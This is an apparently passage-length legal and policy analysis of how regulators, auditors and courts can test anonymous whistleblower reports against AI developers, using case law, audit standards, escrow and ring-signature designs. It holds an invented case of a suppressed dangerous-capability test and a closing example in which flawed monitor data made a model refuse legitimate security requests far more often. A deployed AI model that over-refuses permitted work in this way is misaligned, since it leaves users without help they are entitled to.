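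- **Safeguards:** Did the defence get enough help to make up for the missing chance to question the witness?

No single factor decides whether a trial was fair. The lack of a good reason for a witness's absence counts heavily against it but doesn't automatically make it unfair. A conviction can rest on untested evidence that was decisive if safeguards let the court properly judge how reliable that evidence is.

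The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015) applied the questions to a robbery. Two Latvian women had told an investigating judge that men robbed them in their flat in Göttingen, then returned to Latvia and refused to come back for the trial. The German trial court offered them protection, expenses and a video link, but a Latvian judge cancelled the video hearing on medical grounds. The Strasbourg judges accepted that there was a good reason for the women's absence. They also found the women's statements decisive, since phone taps and location data put the accused at the flat but couldn't show what he did there. Although the trial court had handled the statements cautiously, the Strasbourg judges found the trial unfair by nine votes to eight, because the prosecutors had known that the women were about to leave and could have let a defence lawyer question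 them first.

A regulator that takes reports through an anonymous inbox runs the same risk, because the source may stop replying at any time. Officials should therefore ask the source the questions the developer is likely to raise in the first week, before the developer knows about the report.

The Strasbourg Court also counts it as a safeguard if the defence can send an absent witness written questions, or if the defence knows her name and can investigate her motives for lying. Only written questions are possible with an anonymous witness. Yilmaz (2024), in *Should the European Court of Human Rights Treat the Anonymous and the Absent Witness Equally?*, asks whether one test should cover both kinds of witness. There is a good case for requiring more corroboration when the witness is anonymous.

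In the invented case of the memo about the 12 March test, the author's fear of being fired would be a good reason to keep her anonymous. The logs would be enough to prove that the model succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts, so her word wouldn't be decisive on that point. It probably would be decisive for her claim that a manager told four people to leave the test out, since nothing else supports it.

### How far the test reaches company fines

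All of these judgments concern criminal trials. The Strasbourg Court also treats some regulatory fines as criminal, including a €6 million competition fine in *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011). But in *Jussila v. Finland* (2006) it held that the guarantees of a criminal trial don't apply with full strictness outside the core of criminal law, and it put competition fines outside that core.

The EU is not a party to the Convention, but its own Charter gives the matching rights the same meaning. EU judges had already ruled in the Mannesmann case that anonymous evidence can't prove a cartel by itself. A developer facing a fine under the AI Act could probably rely on that ruling, but it would have a weaker claim to question the anonymous author. A temporary restriction on a model probably doesn't count as a criminal charge, so the developer would have to rely on the more general right to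 be heard.

### Special advocates

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who reads secret evidence and contests it for someone who may not see it. They work in closed material procedures, in which an English court may decide a case partly on evidence that one side never sees. Before Parliament extended the procedure to civil claims generally in 2013, the government could protect intelligence in such a claim only by having the court exclude it, so neither side could use it. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the former judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, ministers believed this forced them to settle claims they might have defended.

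The 2013 law also covers challenges to government decisions, so a developer that contested a British order against its model could already face a closed hearing. Such a hearing is available only for material whose disclosure would harm national security. An intercepted message might qualify, but the name of an ordinary whistleblower normally wouldn't.

The special advocate first argues that the government should disclose more, then challenges whatever stays secret, for example by pointing out that two intelligence reports share a source. Her main handicap is her restricted contact with the person she represents. Under the English court rule, *Special advocate* (2016), she may talk to that person freely only until she receives the secret material. After that she needs the court's permission, and the court must show the government her proposed message and give it a chance to object. The person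 may still write to her through a lawyer, but without permission she may only acknowledge the letter.

Suppose an intelligence report claims that a foreign group used a certain account on 3 June to write attack code with a developer's model, but the developer's records show that it closed the account on 1 June. The special advocate knows the date but not that the account was closed, and the developer doesn't know to check. If she asks the developer about the account, she reveals what the government knows. Before she reads anything secret, the developer could reduce the problem by giving her a list of all its account closures for the year, but it can't anticipate every allegation. In an ordinary case, the client tells his lawyer where the hostile witnesses are weak, as Lord Bingham pointed out in a judgment quoted in *Closed material procedures in English family law* (2017).

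This restriction is tighter than the EU confidentiality ring's, because the developer hires the ring's members and they work for it. A special advocate represents the excluded party's interests but isn't responsible to that party. The government's law officers appoint the advocate, and in the early cases some terrorism suspects refused to take part because those officers also advised the ministers detaining them. Since about 2005, the excluded party has almost always chosen its advocate from the cleared lawyers.

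*Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (Chamberlain, 2026) describes an incident in January 2026 that tested the system's independence. Rachel Toney, a special advocate for a Guantanamo prisoner who alleges that British intelligence was complicit in his torture, had used papers from an earlier case to win a ruling that the government must search more widely for documents. The intelligence services then pressed for their return. While she was out, three government staff went through the safe in her chambers, took her files and notes, and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One belonged to the legal team opposing her client, and another came from the office that is supposed to support special advocates independently.

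Lawyers for the intelligence services had considered reporting her to her professional regulator. The judge, Chamberlain, found no basis for criticising her. He declined to find that the services had acted for an improper purpose, and held that the removal of the papers was unsatisfactory but not unlawful. The papers were back in her safe soon after a hearing on 6 February. An AI regulator that set up a similar scheme would need to house the advocates' papers and support staff outside its own legal department.

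A Society of Conservative Lawyers publication distinguishes problems like this, which better support could prevent, from problems "hard-wired" into closed procedures. The limit on talking to the client is one of the hard-wired problems.

### What a gist has to contain

A special advocate can do much more if the excluded party knows enough about the allegations to instruct her. In *A and others v United Kingdom* (2009), the Strasbourg Court considered foreign nationals whom Britain had detained as terrorism suspects. Some knew of specific allegations, such as meeting named people at particular places and on particular dates, and could have offered an alibi. The government accused two others of raising money for terrorists and showed them evidence about the money, but withheld everything that linked it to terrorism. The Court held that those two couldn't effectively challenge their detention.

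Later that year, in *Home Secretary v AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the ruling to control orders, which imposed curfews and similar limits on suspects who hadn't faced trial. Neuberger (2013), in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No. 1)*, quotes the test from *AF*. The suspect must receive enough information about the allegations to give "effective instructions" to his advocate, though he needn't learn the sources or every detail. If he sees only general assertions and the secret evidence is decisive, the hearing is unfair "however cogent" that evidence is. The government then dropped AF's order because it didn't want to tell him more.

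The EU Court of Justice reached similar results in two 2013 judgments. ZZ, a dual French and Algerian national, had lived in Britain for years when officials refused to let him back in on security grounds. The Court held that he must be told at least the essence of those grounds, even if the evidence itself stayed secret. *Kadi II* concerned a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. The Court rejected one allegation, about companies in Albania, as too vague because it didn't identify the companies, the dates or the extremists involved. The other allegations were specific enough to answer, but the EU authorities had produced no evidence for them. EU courts don't use special advocates, so the judges have to test secret evidence themselves.

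Applied to AI, these cases require the gist to include whatever connects the developer's conduct to the danger. The allegation "Your model produced code that an attacker used" is like the evidence about the money, since every coding model produces code. The developer also needs to know roughly when the attack happened, what kind of attack it was, and why officials think the code came from its model.

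The right to a gist has limits. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused one to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination, partly because his liberty wasn't at stake. An AI engineer who loses a job over a secret report might therefore see less than a terrorism suspect would. And if only one person saw what happened, even a vague gist may identify her, and the authority must then choose between exposing her and dropping the allegation.

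### Bank Mellat

Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank with about 20 million customers, faced both secret evidence and a restriction imposed without notice. In October 2009, the UK Treasury ordered every firm in the British financial sector to stop dealing with the bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The order shut down the bank's British business. That year the bank had issued more than $11 billion in letters of credit (payment guarantees for trade), about a quarter of them for business in Britain.

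When the bank went to court, it received a gist of the secret evidence and had special advocates under a parallel version of the same rule. One of them, Martin Chamberlain, later judged Toney's case. The first judge upheld the order in an open judgment and wrote a shorter secret one. He cited the secret judgment for findings that two of the bank's former customers had helped the nuclear programme.

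By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the bank was no longer disputing those findings, but the Treasury's lawyer told the justices that the secret judgment might affect the outcome. They agreed by five votes to four to hold a closed hearing, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 1)* (2013). It lasted about 20 minutes, and Neuberger concluded that there had been "no point" in reading the secret judgment. Judges find such requests hard to refuse because they can't tell that a secret document is irrelevant until they have read it. Neuberger advised later appeal courts to make the side asking for a closed hearing explain, in open court as far as possible, why it needs one.

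Bank Mellat won on other grounds. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a majority of the UK Supreme Court, six to three, thought fairness required the Treasury to give the bank notice and a chance to respond, unless notice would have been impractical or defeated the order's purpose. The bank could rearrange its affairs as easily after the order as before it, so the Treasury gained nothing by withholding notice. The Treasury could also have disclosed beforehand what the courts later made it disclose. The three dissenters replied that Parliament had written a detailed procedure without a right to prior notice, and that the bank could go to court afterwards.

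A narrower majority of five to four held that the Treasury had no rational basis for singling out this bank, because any bank might unknowingly handle payments for a weapons programme and comparable banks posed the same risk. A developer could make the same argument if a regulator restricted its model because of a jailbreak that also works on its competitors' models. The regulator would need evidence about those other models to answer it, which secret evidence about one company may not include.

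The exception to notice might matter more for AI than it did for the bank. A developer that expected an order could publish its model's weights for anyone to download, which no later order could undo. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, a few hours' notice would usually be much less risky.

### Questions through an anonymous inbox

The AI Office could pass the developer's written questions to the source through its existing anonymous inbox, which AIWI describes as certified for secure two-way messages. An official would first remove any questions that could identify the source, who would answer the rest under a report number. The official would see the full answers and give the developer an edited version.

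For the memo, the developer could ask how many of the 14 successes used the password left in the model's instructions. If the source replies that she doesn't know because she saw only a summary, the developer has found a gap in her evidence. If the developer asks who sat next to the manager at the meeting, the official should refuse to pass the question on, because an answer would suggest that the source was in the room. He could instead ask her privately and tell the developer only whether she claims to have heard the instruction herself.

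An official can check whether an anonymous source is guessing by asking about something that never happened. Suppose the records show that the company's lawyers never reviewed the safety report. The official could ask whether the manager spoke before or after the legal review. A source who was there might say that she knows of no review, while someone inventing the story may pick an answer. A sincere source can also fall for a trick question, so one mistake shouldn't count for much.

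Written questions are weaker than cross-examination because the source has days to think and can consult a friend or a document. The style or timing of her answers may also reveal who she is, so the official should paraphrase them and wait before passing them on. If each round takes three days, four rounds use 12 of the 21 days that the EU regulation guarantees for a reply.

### An intermediary who checks the author's position

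An intermediary whom both sides trust could check the author's identity instead of questioning her about the facts. She would show the intermediary her contract and proof that she could open the test results. The intermediary would then tell the regulator only that the report came from an evaluator with direct access to the results.

In the earlier worked example, learning that the report came from an evaluator rather than a person with a grudge raised the probability of a defect from 34% to 74%. An intermediary can provide almost the same benefit without naming the source. If she recognises every genuine evaluator but mistakenly certifies one in ten of the people with a grudge, the likelihood ratio is 37 and the probability of a defect is 66%.

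An evaluator who passes this check may still hold a grudge. The intermediary can ask about pay disputes and rejected promotions, but she will mostly hear the author's side. The developer can challenge the intermediary's method and independence, but not the author. Certifying a very specific position would also defeat the purpose, since a description like "one of the two people who ran the March test" would nearly identify the author.

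AIWI offers to connect people inside AI companies with pro bono lawyers, even if they contact it anonymously. A lawyer could act as an intermediary, and her duty of confidentiality would make it harder for the developer to obtain the author's name, though a court might sometimes order her to disclose it. But a lawyer who represents the author isn't neutral, so the developer would find a retired judge approved by both the regulator and the industry more convincing. Whoever does the job will hold a list of names that others want to steal, and should destroy the proof of identity once it is no longer needed.

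### Replication by a neutral evaluator

If the report is about what a model does, the regulator can ignore the author and have a neutral laboratory repeat the test. The laboratory needs the prompts, the scoring method and the exact version of the model. The developer learns the result and, ideally, the method, and the author can stay anonymous even to the laboratory. Anthropic ran its comparison in the Fable 5 dispute itself, so the test was not neutral in this way.

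Both sides should agree beforehand on what will count as confirmation. According to the memo, 14 of 40 attempts succeeded (35%), while the developer's earlier test found 2 successes in 40 (5%). The two sides might agree that a new run of 40 attempts confirms the memo if at least 8 succeed. The test would then wrongly fail to confirm the memo about 1.2% of the time if the true rate is 35%, and wrongly confirm it less than 0.1% of the time if the true rate is 5%. Without an agreed threshold, each side could claim that a result of 7 supported its position.

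The laboratory can protect the author further by hiding the relevant prompts among many others. If it runs the power-station test along with thirty unrelated ones, a developer watching the traffic can't tell which test prompted the inquiry. This takes more computing time, and it works less well if the disputed test needs an unusual setup.

Replication exposes honest mistakes and invented results equally well, but it shows little about what people did or intended. If the developer supplies a repaired model under the old version number, the laboratory may fail to reproduce the reported problem and wrongly discredit the author. To prevent this, the laboratory should compare the model's digital fingerprint with one the developer recorded before the dispute. Few laboratories can test the most advanced models, and those that can may depend on developers for access or future contracts. The regulator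 could reduce that pressure by paying for the test and choosing the laboratory.

### Information escrow

An information escrow holds an allegation until somebody else makes a matching one. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed it in a 2012 article, *Information Escrows*, with sexual harassment as a main example. Many victims don't want to be the first to complain but would be willing to be the second. In AI governance, an employee could deposit a sealed report that a particular manager suppressed a safety test. If a colleague deposited a report about the same event, the escrow would send both to the regulator. Until then, neither the regulator nor the developer would learn of the first report.

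Matching reports from an escrow are better evidence than two ordinary letters, because neither source could read the other's report first. In the earlier example, a second report raised the probability of a defect from 34% to 84% only if it was independent. The escrow can't stop two friends from agreeing on a story before they deposit their reports, so an official should still question them separately. The developer can answer the combined allegation once it is notified, but it can't challenge a report still in the escrow.

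Whether an escrow uncovers more wrongdoing than direct reporting depends on how much more willing it makes people to report. Suppose four employees heard the manager's instruction and each has a 20% chance of reporting it to a regulator. The chance that at least one reports is 59%. If they were no more willing to use the escrow, the chance of getting the two deposits it needs would be only 18%. If knowing they wouldn't be alone raised each person's willingness to 50%, that chance would be 69%, and the regulator would get at least two accounts instead of possibly just one.

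The delay is dangerous when a model is already causing harm. If only one engineer knows about a serious fault, her warning would stay in escrow forever. The system could let her set a date for releasing the report even without a match, or include a question at the start about whether anyone is in immediate danger.

A manager could also abuse the escrow by depositing a false complaint against himself to find out whether a real one exists. To prevent this, the escrow should never tell depositors about a match, and an official should check depositors' identities before acting. The escrow also has to match reports that describe the same event differently, such as "the March cyber test" and "the power-station evaluation". A form with fixed fields for the date and model version would help, though every extra field makes the sealed report more revealing if someone breaks in.

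### Ring signatures

A ring signature proves that one member of a group signed a message without revealing which member. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman introduced it in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), using the example of a cabinet member who wants a journalist to know that a leak about the prime minister is genuine.

Suppose a developer's safety team has 40 members, and each has a pair of digital keys. The public key is on a list that anyone can read, and the owner keeps the private key secret. Each public key defines a calculation that anyone can run forwards but only the owner can run backwards. Member number 17 wants to sign her memo:

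1. Her software turns the text of the memo into a number, h. Changing one word would give a different number.
2. It picks a random input for each of the other 39 members and runs their calculations forwards to get 39 outputs.
3. The rule is that all 40 outputs must combine to give h, so the other 39 fix what her own output has to be. In a simplified ring of three that uses addition, if h is 50 and the other outputs are 12 and 30, hers must be 8.
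4. She uses her private key to run her own calculation backwards and find the input that gives this output.
5. She sends the regulator the memo and all 40 inputs.

The regulator runs the 40 calculations forwards and checks that the outputs combine to give h. Somebody must have used a private key to make the outputs fit, but all 40 inputs look equally random. The real scheme combines the outputs with a cipher because simple addition would be easier to forge. Her colleagues don't have to agree to this or even know about it.

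If the regulator has no other clues, each of the ring's 40 members has a 2.5% chance of being the author. But the memo mentions a meeting that only four people attended. If she writes that she was there, the chance for each of those four rises to 25%, no matter how good the cryptography is. The ring can also include only people who have published a key, so if just 12 members of the team have done so, she can hide among only 12 people.

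The signature proves that the signer belongs to the team, but it doesn't prove that the memo is true. In the earlier example, if the person with a grudge works outside the team, a valid signature rules that person out and raises the probability of the defect from 34% to 74%. If that person is one of the 40, the probability stays at 34%, because they can also produce a valid signature. The developer can challenge the list of keys and dispute the memo's contents, but it can't question the author.

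An ordinary ring signature also lets one person sign two memos and appear to be two people. Linkable versions add a tag that shows when the same private key has signed twice. In common designs, though, anyone who later obtains the private keys can work out whose tag it is. In the original scheme, even someone who seized all 40 private keys couldn't identify the signer. A regulator worried about duplicate reports would prefer the linkable version, while an employee who expects her company to search her laptop would prefer the original.

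The company shouldn't create the keys. If it kept copies of the private keys, it could forge a report from its own safety team, then expose the report as false to discredit the channel. An employee who signs may want to reveal herself later, for example to claim protection against retaliation. In a method Rivest and his colleagues described, she generates the other members' inputs from a secret number and keeps that number as proof that she signed.

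### The designs compared

The ratings in the table are rough and assume that competent people run each design. A regulator can combine several designs, for instance by asking for a ring signature on the first message and then sending questions through the inbox.

| Design | Protection of the source | Ability to expose error or malice | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-witness safeguards in court | Strong for an anonymous witness; none for a named one who stays away | Good if there is independent corroboration, weak otherwise | Months or years | High |
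| Special advocate | Strong, since the client never sees the secret evidence | Moderate; a skilled lawyer challenges it without the client's knowledge of the facts | Months or years | High |
| Gist | Depends on how much detail it contains | Good for errors the developer can check in its records; weak for malice | Days | Low |
| Questions through an anonymous inbox | Strong if an official edits questions and answers | Moderate for both | One to three weeks | Low |
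| Intermediary | Strong against the developer, but one person knows the name | Good for false claims about the author's job; weak for a real insider's mistakes or grudges | Days | Moderate |
| Neutral replication | Very strong, since nobody needs the author | Very good for claims about a model; almost none for claims about people | Days or weeks | Moderate to high |
| Information escrow | Strong until a match, then depends on the regulator | Good for one person's mistake or lie; weak if authors collude | Unpredictable, and perhaps never | Moderate to set up, then low |
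| Ring signature | Strong in a large group, unless the contents narrow it down | Exposes outsiders posing as staff, but not insiders who are wrong or lying | Seconds, once everyone has keys | Low after setup |

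## Audits, penalties, appeals and the correction of mistakes

A neutral laboratory can repeat a test without speaking to the person who reported the problem, but an auditor usually has to interview people, and some will talk only if the auditor keeps their names out of the report. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, so regulators will soon be reading findings that originated with employees they can't identify.

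### What an auditor does with an unnamed source

AI auditing has no settled professional standards yet, and the closest guides come from audits of company accounts and public programmes. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers fraud in financial audits. It treats any allegation of fraud that an auditor learns of during an audit as suspected fraud, with no exception for anonymous allegations, so she can't ignore an unsigned letter. She can't treat the letter as proof either, because the difficulty of detecting fraud doesn't justify accepting "less than persuasive audit evidence". She also doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law. According to IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), the revised standard newly requires auditors to understand the company's whistleblower programme.

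Auditors of US public programmes follow *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, which is published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Under *Chapter 8*, on performance audits, a finding needs "sufficient, appropriate evidence". The *Requirements* on evidence suggest comparing unverified information with outside sources such as other audits. The Yellow Book also treats testimony as more reliable when people can speak freely than when they may feel intimidated, which supports confidential interviews. But it gives more weight to witnesses who are unbiased and have direct knowledge, and readers of an audit report can't judge either quality in an unnamed witness.

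Auditors may leave confidential or sensitive information out of a Yellow Book report if they disclose the omission and explain the reason for it. They can therefore withhold a name, but they still need enough evidence for their findings.

Suppose an employee privately tells an auditor that the company released a model in May without the safety review its policy requires. The auditor asks for the review records of every release that year. If the May record is missing, the auditor can report the gap without mentioning the employee. If the record exists but its file history shows that someone created it in June, the auditor has even stronger evidence. If the records look complete and only the employee's word contradicts them, the auditor shouldn't report that the review never happened. The auditor could report an unconfirmed allegation, but the company might then guess who made it.

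Under the Yellow Book, auditors also ask the audited organisation's responsible officials for their views on the findings and include those views in the report. If the officials object, the auditors either change the finding or explain why they disagree. In the example, the developer might answer that the review took place on a call on 4 May and produce the calendar entry and notes.

### The Illinois and California audit laws

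Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as broadly similar to the California and New York laws except for the audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same $500 million revenue test as California's law. An auditor must check each year whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on its safety framework and public reports, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the Act doesn't stop it from replacing one whose findings it disliked.

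The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any, and it has no procedure for disputing a finding. An auditor who adopts the Yellow Book will ask for the developer's views. Another auditor might not, but the report must explain any material deviation from the rules and the reasons for it, which is hard to do without asking the developer. A developer would be wise to include a right to comment on the draft in its contract with the auditor.

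The Act also has no rule on unnamed sources. The report must describe the audit's method and "the nature of the information reviewed", and a line such as "interviews with twelve members of the safety team" would probably satisfy that. The developer receives the full report and has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Protecting an employee's identity isn't a separate ground, so an auditor who wants to protect a source has to leave identifying details out of the report. The state also receives the redacted version, so the attorney general may know less about an accusation than the accused company does.

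An employee who talks to the auditor also takes a legal risk. The Act forbids retaliation against risk staff who report to the state, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Outside auditors aren't on that list, though the state's general Whistleblower Act might cover some conversations with them. The Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably apply the exemption to Section 20 reports, as the legislature must have meant, but an employee deciding whether to write to the attorney general might want more certainty.

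California has chosen to regulate auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which concerns organisations that verify AI systems' compliance with state law. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit the controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. It doesn't require any developer to commission an audit.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text as enacted, which requires the auditor to give the audited company the results and "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of those results", and to disclose material gaps in the evidence. This helps a developer much more than anything in the Illinois Act. If a finding depends on one employee's account, the auditor seems to have to either show the company some version of that account or drop the finding. The auditor must also keep the supporting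 documentation for at least ten years, so interview notes that name a source could become a target for hackers or a court order long after the audit. A licensed accountant counts as meeting the report requirements if the report covers the same subjects and follows the accountancy profession's standards, so how much of the evidence the developer sees may depend on whether its auditor is an accountant.

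An earlier draft in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* limited when auditors could reveal an audited company's confidential information, with exceptions that included court orders and official inquiries. The enacted text has no such clause, and even the draft did not protect the secrets of the company's employees.

AB 1405 gives auditors better protection than it gives the companies they audit. Before the state removes an auditor from the registry, it must give the auditor written notice of its grounds and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. A company that disputes a finding has no equivalent right. An employee could report the auditor for misconduct through a form open to "natural persons", but the state doesn't have to investigate, and removing the auditor wouldn't withdraw the finding.

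### What a fine has to prove

Under Illinois's audit rules, an adverse finding can lead to a penalty only if the attorney general sues, and the court then hears the evidence for itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue, and the published finding may do more damage.

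The EU's fines are much larger, and the European Commission imposes them itself. The Commission's online text of Article 101 of the AI Act sets the ceiling at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the ceiling would be €15 million, or 15% of turnover.

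A regulator has to prove more to impose a fine than to restrict a model, because a fine punishes conduct. A restriction responds to a risk, and the regulator can lift it when a test no longer finds that risk. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets the amount. In the invented case of the March memo, logs showing 14 successes in 40 attempts might justify restricting the model. To impose a fine, the Commission would also have to show that the developer had a duty to report that test, that someone left it out knowingly or carelessly, and how long the omission lasted.

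After the Mannesmann ruling, the Commission would take a large risk by charging the developer with deliberate concealment on the anonymous author's word alone. It would do better to drop that allegation and argue from the logs that a careful company would have reported the worse result. EU courts also apply the presumption of innocence to competition fines and give the company the benefit of any doubt, and they would probably do the same for AI Act fines.

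The Commission can also delay a fine, as discussed under the action threshold, so it has time to give the developer access to the case file and hear the developer's answer first.

### What EU judges can change

Article 101(5) gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines on providers of general-purpose models. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on their own view of the right amount, rather than the Commission's. A developer has two months and ten days to bring its case, normally in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The General Court will therefore usually be the only court that fully examines whether an anonymous memo is credible.

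Judges review other Commission decisions, including an order to take a model off the market, only for legality. They can annul a decision if the Commission lacked the power to take it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers, but they can't replace it with their own.

Suppose the Commission fines a developer €60 million for a breach lasting twelve months, and the judges find that only unreliable anonymous evidence supports the first eight months. They can end the dispute by setting a new fine, perhaps €25 million. But suppose the Commission has banned a model for six months when the evidence justified only two weeks. The judges can annul the order, but they can't replace it with a two-week ban, so the Commission would have to decide again.

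Review of legality can still be demanding. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusions. Withholding a method can also lead a court to annul a decision. In 2013 the Commission blocked a merger between the parcel companies UPS and TNT, relying partly on a statistical model of prices. It had changed the model late in the case without showing UPS the final version. The General Court annulled the decision in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2019. UPS only had to show that it might have defended itself better with the final model, not that it would have won. A developer could use the same argument if the Commission relied on an AI evaluation and withheld the final scoring method.

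In *Galp Energía España v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice confined unlimited jurisdiction to the amount of the fine. Judges may consider new evidence when they set that amount, but they can't use it to establish a breach that the Commission failed to prove. If the anonymous memo proves unreliable in court, the Commission can't use a new witness to prove the breach instead. The judges also don't search the file for errors on their own, so the developer has to raise its objections to the evidence and support them. An appeal can also increase the fine. In 2007 the lower court slightly raised a cartel fine on the chemicals company BASF after withdrawing a discount for co-operation.

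### Who else can go to court

Businesses that depend on a model will find it much harder than its developer to challenge a decision about the model in the EU courts. Under the test from *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a business can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if the decision affects it because of attributes that set it apart from everybody else. The Court of Justice refused to hear Plaumann, a clementine importer, on a decision about import duty because anybody could start importing clementines. Anybody can also build a product on a general-purpose model, so a start-up that lost its business when the Commission withdrew the model would probably fail the same test.

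The start-up could ask to join the developer's case as an intervener. It would have to show an interest in the result and could only support one side's claims, so it would have no case to join if the developer settled. A downstream provider that complains about a developer may be better placed to bring its own challenge. In *Metro v Commission* (1977), the Court let a wholesaler challenge a decision partly because EU rules had entitled it to complain. Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives downstream providers a right to complain, so they could make the same argument if the Commission rejected their complaint.

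To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show that the order caused it a concrete loss that a ruling could repair. Legion LegalTech, which lost access to Fable 5, had a good argument that it met this test. But the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and courts normally dismiss a case once they have nothing left to order. A customer with standing may therefore never get a ruling on a short suspension.

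In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, put small firms' concerns before the judges by filing amicus briefs, which are submissions from people who are not parties to a case. It described a two-person start-up that sells logistics software to a defence contractor and has Claude write its tests. No trace of Claude remains in the product, and the founders couldn't tell whether they were breaking a ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. By ACT's own account, Judge Lin cited its brief repeatedly when she blocked one of the designations in March 2026. An amicus can't demand documents or appeal, but ACT gave the court the kind of example that Anthropic would have had trouble supplying itself.

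State AI laws do not give customers a right to sue. The Illinois Act expressly creates no private right of action, and Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York's RAISE Act has the same provision. It adds that California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general, although covered employees there can sue over retaliation.

When an AI company closes a user's account, the terms of service usually decide what she can claim, because the company is private. In the EU, she may also have rights under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which generally lets people demand human intervention and contest a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules to drivers whom Uber had removed after its software flagged possible fraud. The court found that Uber's staff had played too small a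 part in the decisions to take them outside Article 22. A consultant who earns her living through an AI account could try the same argument, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes probably couldn't, because losing the account wouldn't affect him seriously enough.

The outcome for an employee named in a report depends heavily on where he works. In *Linfood Cash & Carry v Thomson* (1989), Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal set out what an employer should do before dismissing someone on an informant's word. The employer should take a written statement with dates, places and the informant's reasons for being there, look for corroboration, and check whether the informant bears a grudge. It should then show the accused employee the statement without the identifying details and take his answers back to the informant. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a manager without giving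 a reason, so a manager falsely accused in an anonymous report may have no way to contest it unless his contract protects him.

### Restrictions, fines and published findings

A regulator can lift a restriction quickly, but the affected businesses rarely recover their losses. EU institutions have to pay damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law that directly caused the loss. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion after the courts annulled the Commission's decision to block its purchase of TNT, which FedEx had bought in the meantime. The General Court rejected the claim in 2022 because UPS hadn't shown that the Commission's failure to disclose its econometric model caused the loss. In Britain, Bank Mellat sued for damages after winning in the Supreme Court. The government settled in 2019, almost ten years after the original order, and a start-up would probably run out of money well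 before then.

A fine is the easiest measure to reverse because the authority can repay it with interest. In 2024 the Court of Justice made the Commission pay Deutsche Telekom about €1.8 million in interest on a refund of about €12 million. Even a full refund doesn't bring back customers who left after reading about the fine.

When a published finding is wrong, the correction needs to reach the same readers. The Yellow Book has a good rule for this. If auditors learn after publication that they lacked sufficient evidence for a finding, they must tell the people who received the report, take the report off their website and post a notice of its removal. The Illinois Act has no such rule. A developer could publish its own rebuttal next to the audit report, but readers would have reason to discount it, and a correction signed by the auditor would be more credible.

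People criticised in a decision that isn't addressed to them have the greatest need for a correction, because they usually can't appeal. In *Pergan v Commission* (2007), the Commission had described Pergan, a chemicals company, as a member of a cartel but hadn't fined it because too much time had passed, so Pergan had no decision of its own to challenge. The court held that the Commission couldn't publish the accusation because Pergan was entitled to be presumed innocent. A manager named in an AI Act decision only because of an anonymous memo could ask the Commission to remove his name on similar grounds.

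### Undoing a retraining

When a model has been retrained on a mistake, nobody can remove only what it learned from that mistake, because retraining changes billions of weights at once and no record shows which example caused which changes. To undo the mistake, the developer needs a copy of the weights from before the retraining, along with the tests it ran at the time.

In the earlier example of a monitor with many false flags, a developer trained its model on 1,090 flagged sessions, of which about 1,000 were innocent. Suppose it discovers the mistake three months later. It could proceed as follows:

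1. It loads the saved copy and checks its digital fingerprint to make sure that nobody has altered it.
2. It runs the same tests on the saved copy and the current model. If the old version refused 4% of legitimate security requests and the new one refuses 31%, the retraining or something after it did the damage.
3. It trains the saved copy on the 90 sessions that contained real violations, so the original problem doesn't come back.
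4. It repeats the three months of later improvements on that version, or gives them up.
5. It tests the result and tells its customers, because some will have rewritten their products to work around the refusals.

The fourth step can cost far more than the others, so a developer might prefer to train the current model on extra examples of legitimate security work. This is cheaper, but it fixes only the refusals that somebody thought to test for.

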